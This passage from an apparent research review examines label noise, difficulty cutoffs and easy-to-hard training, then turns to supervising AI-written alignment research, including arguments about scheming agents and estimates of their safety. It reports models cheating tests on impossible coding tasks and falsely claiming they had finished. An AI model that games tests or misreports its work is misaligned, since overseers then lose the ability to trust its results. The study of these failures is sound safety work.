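Training on the hardest problems gave the best results every time, but beat training on a random selection by only 1 to 5 points. Training on the easiest problems gave much worse results than any other selection, though this gap nearly disappeared for Llama-3.1-8B, which was much weaker to begin with. The abstract reports gains of up to 47%, but the largest gain in these results is about 40 points. The paper also reports better performance on a much harder competition, but the improvement was from five to six problems solved out of 15.

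The training method explains why very easy problems taught the stronger models so little. Pikus and colleagues used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question and learns from the difference between those that earn a reward and those that don't. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. For a group of eight answers, each with probability p of being right, the chance of a mixed group is

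1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

This is about 8% for a problem the model solves 99% of the time, 99% for one it solves half of the time, and 34% for one it solves 5% of the time. A problem the model never solves is as useless as one it always solves, so the method favours problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The hardest tenth of a set of grade-school problems probably contains many of these.

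Grade-school problems that are hard for a model may still be easy for adults. The results in the table are therefore compatible with training only on tasks that people label reliably, as long as the developer picks the ones that are hard for the model.

Hard examples also helped in a translation task that requires correct technical terms. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) compared training sets of equal size and found that term accuracy rose from 78.7% with no hard examples to 89.9% with only hard ones. A set with one quarter hard examples achieved 71% of that improvement. If this holds more widely, a developer could get most of the benefit of covering hard examples from a fairly small number of them.

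### Why the results differ

| | Hard for whom | Training method | What easy training was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Mostly people | Examples in the prompt, a small classifier, fine-tuning | Hard training and no training |
| Sun and colleagues | People | Fine-tuning, reward models, reinforcement learning | Training on all levels |
| Kordi and colleagues | Models | Fine-tuning | No training |
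| Pikus and colleagues | The model in training | Reinforcement learning | Random, medium and hard selections |

Some of the conflict comes from comparing easy data with different baselines, either no training or training on hard data. Suppose a model scores 50% on hard questions without training and 51% after training on either easy or hard data. Easy data then recovers 100% of the gain from hard data, even though it raises the score by only one point. On ARC, Kordi and colleagues saw almost no gain from training on any tenth of the data, while Hase and colleagues saw easy data do as well as hard data.

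The measure of difficulty also affects how much coverage a cutoff loses. Human and model difficulty are only weakly related, so a set of questions that are easy for people contains many that are hard for models, as Kordi and colleagues point out when explaining why their results differ from earlier ones. This suggests that a cutoff based on human difficulty loses less coverage than their own experiment would imply, because the easy set still spans much of the range of difficulty for the model.

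Fine-tuning on written answers also seems to transfer less well than other methods. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models only on small problems, as measured by the number of points and connections in a graph. Every method except plain fine-tuning improved performance on larger problems, and GRPO generalized best.

The amount of data may explain much of what remains. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) split three datasets into thirds by the length of the worked solution and fine-tuned the same model on each third. The easiest third gave the best results for two datasets, and the middle third did for the other. Removing the hardest tenth of examples helped when the training set was small and hurt when it was large.

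They then generated arithmetic problems that need from 2 to 20 operations, which let them control difficulty exactly. Models trained on easy problems improved on easy tests and got worse on hard ones. Models trained on a small number of very hard problems got worse at everything, because they had too few examples to learn even those problems. The best training difficulty rose with more data and with a stronger starting model. If the same is true of human labels, a cutoff that works for 5,000 labels could be too low for 50,000.

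A mixture of difficulties is often a safe choice. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models that learned from a stronger model's feedback on only grade-school problems, or only very hard ones, generally did worse than models trained on a wide mixture.

Apart from the simulated errors in the study by Hase and colleagues, these experiments treat the reference answers as correct. They measure how much coverage is lost with a low cutoff, but not how much a high cutoff reduces label quality. This omission is serious for Pikus and colleagues' method, because selecting items that a model fails also selects wrong labels, as the audits of expert benchmarks showed. The damage may be limited in GRPO, because if a reference answer is wrong and the model never gives that answer, no attempt earns a reward and the model learns nothing from the item. The model learns something false only if it sometimes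 makes the same mistake, which is much more likely on yes/no questions than on problems with a numerical answer.

### What a label with errors is worth

For yes/no questions with random errors, learning theory gives a way to convert wrong labels into lost data. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, shows that if a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random, a model with a true error rate R disagrees with the labels at the rate

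e + (1 − 2e) × R

With 20% of the labels wrong, a perfect model disagrees with 20% of them, and a model that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 26%. The better model still looks better, but the gap between the two has shrunk from 10 points to 6. Detecting a smaller gap takes more examples, and the number grows with the inverse square of the gap. Reaching a given accuracy therefore takes about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would if all of them were right. Put the other way round, n such labels carry about as much information as

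n × (1 − 2e)²

clean ones. A thousand labels with a 20% error rate are worth about 360 clean labels. Diochnos derives the factor for a number of examples that is sufficient for learning, so the rule is a guide and not an exact exchange rate.

A similar conversion has worked in practice. *Who Said What* (2017) used images of handwritten digits with labels that were right 20% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. A formula based on how much each label reveals about the true digit predicted that 60,000 of these labels would be equivalent to 1,148 clean ones. In practice, about 1,000 clean labels gave results similar to those from the 60,000 noisy ones.

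Suppose a developer has four bands of 1,000 yes/no items each, ordered from easiest to hardest, and must choose a difficulty cutoff. The error rates in this example are invented.

| Band | Error rate in the band | Average error rate up to this band | Clean labels the whole set is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 922 |
| 2 | 8% | 5% | 1,620 |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 1,920 |
| 4 | 35% | 16.25% | 1,823 |

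The best cutoff comes after the third band, even though the error rate climbs steadily and doesn't jump there. Each band adds both information and noise, but in the fourth band the noise outweighs the information, so the developer would do better to discard those 1,000 labels.

The table also shows the price of being too strict. Someone who insisted on labels that are 95% accurate overall would stop after the second band and lose about 16% of the available value. Under the rule, adding a few more items helps as long as their error rate is below

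25% + half of the average error rate so far

After the third band, this limit is 30%, so a developer should accept a much higher rate of random errors than most people probably expect.

Applying the kind of calculation used for the digits to yes/no labels gives lower values (859, 1,427, 1,593 and 1,439) but the same best cutoff, after the third band. Cost can change the choice of cutoff, however. The third band adds 300 clean labels' worth of information, compared with 698 for the second, so a developer with a limited budget and plenty of easy items might prefer to label more easy items instead.

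In Hase and colleagues' simulation, the rule makes a label with a 10% error rate worth almost 1.8 times as much as one with a 20% error rate. The difference is somewhat smaller because their questions had four options, so the wrong labels are spread over three answers. It still helps explain why easy data could give better results there despite being further from the test questions.

### Systematic errors and lost coverage

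The calculation assumes that errors are spread randomly across the items in a band. If 97.5% of the labels in an easy set are right but all the errors fall on one topic that makes up 5% of the set, then half the labels on that topic are wrong, and more data of the same kind won't reveal the right answers.

Diochnos gives a worst-case version of this argument in which an adversary corrupts the training data. The adversary picks a rare kind of item and adds examples of it with the opposite label until both labels are equally common. A model can then be guaranteed an error rate below 5% only if less than 4.8% of the examples are corrupted. If the errors were random, a developer could reach the same target with 20% of the labels wrong by collecting about 2.8 times as much data. A misconception shared by human labelers is more like the adversary's strategy than like random error, because it affects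 the same kind of item every time.

The rule is misleading on a topic where most labels are wrong, because squaring removes the sign. It gives an error rate of 80% the same value as one of 20%, which would be correct only if the developer knew to reverse the labels.

The rule also leaves out coverage, since it gives a clean label on an easy task the same value as one on a hard task. Suppose instead that the developer cares about tasks like those in the fourth band, and that a label's value halves with each band of distance from them.

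| Band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of 1,000 labels, ignoring coverage | 922 | 706 | 360 | 90 |
| Value after halving for each band of distance | 115 | 176 | 180 | 90 |

The easiest band was by far the most valuable, but it is now worth only about as much as the hardest. Most of the value is now in the middle, where labels are reasonably accurate and the tasks are not too far from the target. The factor of one half is a guess. Kordi and colleagues' results suggest a steep loss with distance, while the drop from 74% to 57% over five school years in Hase and colleagues' results suggests a much gentler one. A developer could estimate the factor by training on each band separately and testing on a small set of hard tasks with carefully verified answers.

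### Weighting labels by their accuracy

A cutoff gives every item a weight of either one or zero. Giving less accurate labels a smaller weight in training makes better use of them. For yes/no labels with random errors, the best weight is proportional to 1 − 2e, which gives the four bands weights of 0.96, 0.84, 0.60 and 0.30. Their values then simply add up:

922 + 706 + 360 + 90 ≈ 2,077

This is about 8% more than the 1,920 from the best cutoff, and the fourth band now helps a little instead of doing harm. The weights don't have to be precise. Counting the first two bands fully, the third at a half and the fourth at a quarter would give about 2,046.

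Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, use a weighting of this kind, although they apply it to differences between labelers and leave out the difficulty of items. If a label is "yes" and the labeler is right 80% of the time, their method trains the model as if the answer were "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2. Let L be 1 if the model disagrees with the label and 0 if it agrees. The penalty is then

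0.8 × L + 0.2 × (1 − L) = 0.2 + 0.6 × L

The constant 0.2 makes no difference to training, so the label has an effective weight of 0.6, the same as 1 − 2e.

Weighting requires an estimate of the error rates. Khetan and colleagues estimate them by training a model on the raw labels, measuring how often each labeler disagrees with it, and training again with the new weights. This works even with a single label per item, if each person labels enough items. A developer could do the same for difficulty bands, but a model often gets hard items wrong even when their labels are right, which would make the labels look worse than they are. Auditing a sample is safer. With 200 items from a band with a true error rate of 20%, the estimate has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, which is precise enough for setting weights.

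Giving labels less weight can't correct systematic errors. If labels reflect a misconception, a model trained on them at a weight of 0.3 still learns the wrong answer unless other training data contradicts it. If those items are left out, the model can at least rely on what it learned in pretraining.

### Repeated labels and expert time

Another way to use harder items is to collect several labels for each and take the majority, but the same money could buy labels for new items. At a 20% error rate, three labels on three different items are worth 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 clean labels. If all three labels go to a single item, their majority is wrong 10.4% of the time and is worth only 0.63 clean labels.

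Khetan and colleagues also conclude that labeling many items once is usually better when unlabeled items cost almost nothing. In their theoretical analysis of yes/no labels, one label per item is best when labelers are right at least 82.5% of the time. In their experiments, it was also best at much lower accuracy. In one simulation with ten kinds of image, a fifth of the labelers were always right and the rest guessed, so only about 28% of the labels were correct. One label per image still gave the best results with their method of estimating each labeler's quality, but several labels per image were better with a standard method.

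Labeling items repeatedly becomes more attractive when a developer runs out of items at a given difficulty and would otherwise have to move on to harder ones. The table shows what happens in each of the four bands when every item gets two extra labels.

| Band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate with one label | 2% | 8% | 20% | 35% |
| Error rate with a majority of three | 0.1% | 1.8% | 10.4% | 28.2% |
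| Value of 1,000 items with one label each | 922 | 706 | 360 | 90 |
| Value of 1,000 items with three labels each | 995 | 929 | 627 | 191 |
| Value gained per 1,000 extra labels | 37 | 112 | 134 | 50 |

Extra labels help most in the third band. A developer who has labeled the first three bands once would gain 134 from each additional 1,000 labels in the third band, compared with 90 from starting on the fourth. Labels in the first band are already good enough, and those in the fourth are so poor that even a majority vote of three labels is often wrong. These figures assume that labelers make errors independently, so they don't apply when labelers share a misconception.

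Giving every item the same number of labels is inefficient, as *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* (2014) argues. The paper proposes choosing the next item and labeler together, picking the pair that most reduces the expected error. It builds on Whitehill and colleagues' model of labeler skill and item easiness.

Experts may also be most useful in the middle range. The invented numbers below illustrate why. An expert relabels items from each band, replacing the original label.

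| Band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labeler's error rate | 2% | 8% | 20% | 35% |
| Expert's error rate | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Expert's time per item | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Clean labels gained per expert hour | 1.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 1.4 |

An hour spent on the second or third band gains about five times as much as an hour spent on the fourth, where the expert is slow and still often wrong. If coverage matters, the third band is clearly better than the second. An expert who was fast and accurate on the hardest items would change this result, so a developer would need to time a few experts and check their answers before deciding.

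Having experts label some of the hardest items could still be worthwhile if a small number is enough. In the translation experiment, for example, a training set with one quarter hard examples gave most of the benefit. Expert labels can also correct a misconception that ordinary labelers share, which neither weighting nor repetition can do.

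## Research tasks without an answer key

Studies that rely on reference answers have to leave out questions that people can't label reliably however hard they try, such as unsolved scientific questions. Hase and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work. Open-ended research is full of such questions. A reviewer's judgment that an experiment supports its conclusion is a label, but there is no answer key to check it against.

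### Fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to label. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though it is difficult to specify what makes the answer right. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is also systematically flawed, and they call these tasks hard to supervise.

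Bowkis and colleagues criticise a plan in which AI agents take over more and more alignment research, and each generation of agents helps decide whether the next is safe to use. The plan ends with an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The researchers assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming either, and argue that the estimate could still be badly wrong.

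One reason is that the estimate has to combine many results that depend on the same assumptions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. Each of ten studies gives a reassuring result 90% of the time if the model isn't scheming and 30% of the time if it is. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results lower the chance of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. But if there is also a 10% chance that all ten studies share a false assumption that would make them reassuring whether or not the model is scheming, the same results lower it only to 19%. A reviewer could correctly judge that each study was done carefully and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

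Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, such as saving a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. And because agents share weights and training data, a second agent may repeat the first one's mistake.

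Bowkis and colleagues' evidence from current models supports only part of this. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. This is evidence that models produce bad work when a task is too hard, but not that reviewers miss it. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are currently easy to catch.

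### Whether training on checkable tasks transfers to research

If human approval is a poor label for research, a developer could train an agent on a related task with better labels. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the agent should learn to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. The developer might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those results are known. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent learns to predict the results of flawed tests. The developer also can't measure how well the training transfers to designing experiments without a way to judge those experiments.

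The strongest reply comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who says that there is already substantial transfer from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview Patel published in February 2026, he points out that early language models generalized poorly when trained on a narrow range of text and much better when trained on text from across the internet. He expects the same from reinforcement learning as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. His remaining doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as making a fundamental scientific discovery.

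*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, an online commentary, makes the more modest claim that models trained on verifiable tasks often do well on other tasks, but less well than on the kind they trained on. It adds that more work is verifiable than one might think, once the components of a task are counted. A reviewer can check much of a research project, including whether the code runs and the arithmetic is right, but the example of the ten studies shows what such checks would miss.

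In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in a controlled experiment. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. They rewarded some copies for answers that matched a reference, and trained another on open-ended conversation with rewards from a reward model trained on human preferences. The conversation scores below show how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answers to a comparison model's.

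| Training | MATH-500 | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects, checked answers | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on checkable answers clearly improved conversation. By the measure Hase and colleagues used for easy data, it recovered 45% to 54% of the gain from conversation training on AlpacaEval and 71% to 74% on Arena-Hard. Widening the range of subjects helped only a little. An existing model trained on 46 times as many multi-subject prompts scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval, so more data of this kind didn't close the gap either. This experiment can't rule out Amodei's claim, which concerns much larger models and a wider range of tasks.

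Conversation is also a favourable case, because people can usually tell which of two replies they prefer. Bowkis and colleagues similarly consider writing fuzzy but easy to supervise. Yin and colleagues could calculate how much transferred only because they had a judge for the target task. With research, a model might recover 90% or 20% of the possible gain, and the developer would have no direct way of knowing which.

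Another reply is that developers don't have to be right the first time. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated attempts correct errors in most sciences, but object that an overly optimistic safety estimate could lead developers to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Leike's argument is convincing for failures that are visible and cause limited damage, but less so for a model that behaves well until a failure would be catastrophic.

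Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, takes a position between these two. He thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, and that companies have a strong incentive to solve evaluation problems that hold back valuable automation elsewhere. But he also thinks some alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate, and that solutions from other fields could arrive too late.

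### Easy-to-hard methods on less convenient data

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks make unsupervised elicitation methods look better than they are. They built datasets with three problems that real tasks are likely to have.

| Problem | Data | What the method had to do |
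|---|---|---|
| A misleading feature stands out | Pairs of GSM8K solutions, with a remark that a professor gave one of the two answers | Pick the correct solution |
| A misleading feature stands out | Political comments from the fact-checking site PolitiFact | Judge whether they are accurate |
| The training set is unbalanced | Sequences of ten computer commands, of which 50%, 99% or 100% are safe | Rate malicious sequences as more suspicious |
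| Some questions have no answer | GSM8K solutions mixed with political opinions | Be confident only about the mathematics |

The easy-to-hard method was to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then apply it to the harder tasks. The study also tested unsupervised methods, which use no labels. One, CCS, looks for a pattern in the activations that gives confident, opposite scores to a claim and its denial. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

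The professor's remark supported a randomly chosen solution, so it carried no information, but it lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. On the political comments, nearly every method produced labels that matched the comment's political leaning better than its accuracy, even though the prompt specified accuracy.

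Easy-to-hard training has a serious problem. On easy tasks, the true answer and the answer a well-informed person would give are almost always the same, so labels for those tasks can't teach a model which of the two to follow when they differ.

For the commands, Canavan and colleagues measured the chance that a method rates a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, where guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. The probe isn't trained on those sequences, so the imbalance can't affect it. The data may also contain a shortcut, because 58% of the safe sequences include a step written by a weaker model and none of the malicious ones do.

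The mixture of mathematics and opinions tests whether a method's confidence could show where its labels fail. Canavan and colleagues calculated what share of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. That share would be 50% if a method treated both kinds of claim alike, and close to 100% if it gave strong scores only to the mathematics. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some that were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A developer who kept only the confident labels would still have kept many for questions with no correct answer.

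Neither proposed remedy was reliable. One trains a probe on the easy labels and an unsupervised objective together, hoping that the easy labels will steer it away from misleading features. The other combines the scores of 128 or 256 probes, in case at least some of them track the truth. Combining probes helped in places. On the political comments, the only methods whose labels tracked accuracy more closely than political leaning were combinations of probes found by principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation in data. But both remedies remained overconfident about the opinions, and neither matched the plain easy-to-hard probe on the unbalanced commands.

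These tests were demanding because the easy set, comparing two numbers, was very narrow and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Canavan and colleagues also did not test fine-tuning. A broader easy set and a stronger training method might do better. Their more general warning still applies, because they could see these failures only by using correct labels for the hard data. In real use, those labels would not exist and the failures would go unnoticed.

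### Planting known errors

A developer doesn't need to know the right answer to every question to measure how well people check research. One way is to take work that experts have already verified, insert known errors into some of it, and count how many the checkers find. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) suggests doing this for AI-written research, using errors such as an unsuitable statistical test or test data that leaked into the training set.

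The share of errors caught isn't enough, because a checker who rejects everything catches them all. Signal detection theory combines it with the false alarm rate, the share of sound items that the checker rejects:

sensitivity = z(errors caught) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(90%) = 1.282 and z(5%) = −1.645. Catching 90% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore requires a sensitivity of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93.

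This comes from a model in which the checker finds each item more or less suspicious and rejects everything above a threshold. Suspicion scores for sound items follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and scores for flawed items follow an equally wide curve centred higher. Rejecting only 5% of sound items puts the threshold at 1.645. For 90% of flawed items to score above it, their curve has to be centred 1.282 above the threshold.

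A checker can catch more errors by accepting more false alarms, without getting any better at telling good work from bad:

| False alarms | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught with a sensitivity of 2.93 | 73% | 90% | 98% |
| Errors caught with a sensitivity of 1.645 | 25% | 50% | 79% |

The test needs many items. With 100 flawed and 100 sound ones, a sensitivity of 2.93 has a standard error of about 0.27. At 5% false alarms, the true catch rate could be from about 77% to 97%. Extra sound items are particularly useful because a low false alarm rate is hard to measure. For a checker who catches half the errors, Gan and Gan calculate that using 400 sound items instead of 100 cuts the standard error from 0.25 to 0.16.

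The main weakness of this method is that planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Suppose 20% of the claims in a batch are wrong, and checkers reject 5% of sound claims, 90% of planted errors and only 50% of natural errors. They reject 14% of the batch. A developer who trusts the planted errors would estimate the share of wrong claims as

(rejected − false alarms) / (errors caught − false alarms) = (14% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) ≈ 10.6%

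| | Estimate based on planted errors | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Natural errors caught | 90% | 50% |
| Claims that are wrong | 10.6% | 20% |
| Accepted claims that are wrong | 1.2% | 11.6% |

The estimated error rate among accepted claims is more than nine times too low. These numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to expect real estimates to be too low as well. People can plant only the kinds of error they know about, and Gan and Gan warn that the test measures only those kinds. Natural errors in AI-written research may also have survived training that removed the obvious ones. The work that experts can fully verify is probably simpler than the research the developer cares about.

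Planting subtler errors would narrow the gap between planted and natural errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them. A developer could also give checkers papers whose natural errors were discovered later, and compare the catch rate with that for planted errors.

Even an imperfect test can show which tasks don't belong in the easy set. If checkers miss many planted errors in long arguments, they probably miss natural errors even more often, so the cutoff for the easy set should exclude those arguments. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the labels are good.

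The test result can also go out of date. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors began using AI to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Afterward, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4%. Other changes may explain some of the drop, but checkers who rely on AI assistance should take the test again without it.

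### A slower, better-equipped panel

Planted errors are artificial, so a developer may also want to measure how often the existing labels are wrong. A panel of experts could relabel a random sample, with days instead of minutes for each item and the resources to rerun the experiments. If the panel finds that 10 of 50 labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, not counting the panel's own mistakes.

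Those mistakes are the main problem. As with majority votes, adding people helps much less when they share errors. In the signal-detection model, if n people each have a sensitivity of d, and their impressions of equally sound or equally flawed items have a correlation of r, pooling those impressions gives

combined sensitivity = d × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × r))

The table starts with people who each catch half of the errors, and keeps false alarms at 5%.

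| People on the panel | 1 | 4 | 16 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, independent impressions | 50% | 95% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Errors caught, correlation of 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 73% | 75% |

With a correlation of 0.5, no panel of these people can catch 90% of the errors, however large it is. Adding members from different fields, or who use different methods, would help more than adding members with the same training.

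Extra time helps if the original labelers were rushed, but not if the whole field shares a mistaken assumption. A developer could test whether it helps by having the panel spend progressively more time on parts of the sample. If a day of work finds many errors that an hour missed, and a week finds many more, the panel hasn't found them all. If the count levels off, the remaining labels might be right, or the panel might be unable to see what is wrong. Reviewers of FrontierMath thought that about 5% of its problems contained errors, but an AI-assisted review later led to the correction or removal of 42%.

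Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead using experts on tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard. The experts' verdicts then serve as the answer key for testing whether a checking method helps the non-experts. This gives a clean measurement, but only on tasks that experts can already label reliably. It can't show whether the same method would help experts with problems beyond their own ability.

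### Questions whose answers arrive later

Some research questions that are open today will be answered in a year or two. A developer can ask people to predict whether a result will replicate, store the predictions, and score them when the replication is finished. Bowkis and colleagues propose a quicker test for AI agents, using research completed after the agent's training data ends. Weaker models with older training data could be tested on more completed projects. Human labelers can take the same test if they haven't heard the results.

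This method's advantage over planted errors is that it uses real questions and natural mistakes. However, it covers only the questions that get answered, which are probably the easier ones. Suppose 30% of a set of questions have answers within two years, and labelers were right on 85% of those but on only 60% of the rest. The developer would measure an accuracy of 85%, while the true figure for the whole set is 67.5%. Without assumptions about the unanswered questions, the developer could conclude only that the true figure is between 25.5% and 95.5%.

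A later answer can be wrong too, especially if it comes from people who share the original labelers' assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues note that 19th-century physicists widely believed light travels through a medium called the aether. A label from 1850 that agreed with them would still have looked correct in 1880. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity later led physicists to abandon the idea.

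For the most important safety questions, developers may not be able to wait for the answer. Before releasing a new model, they need a reliable label for whether it will behave dangerously, but the answer comes only after release. The closest substitute is to score earlier judgments about weaker models against how those models behaved after release. This assumes that people will judge stronger models equally well, which is uncertain.

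A developer can also use delayed answers to test a panel. If the panel labels the questions before the answers arrive, the developer can see how often it is right and whether it repeats the ordinary labelers' mistakes. A panel that corrects most of those mistakes deserves more trust on the unanswered questions, though less than its score suggests if those questions are harder.
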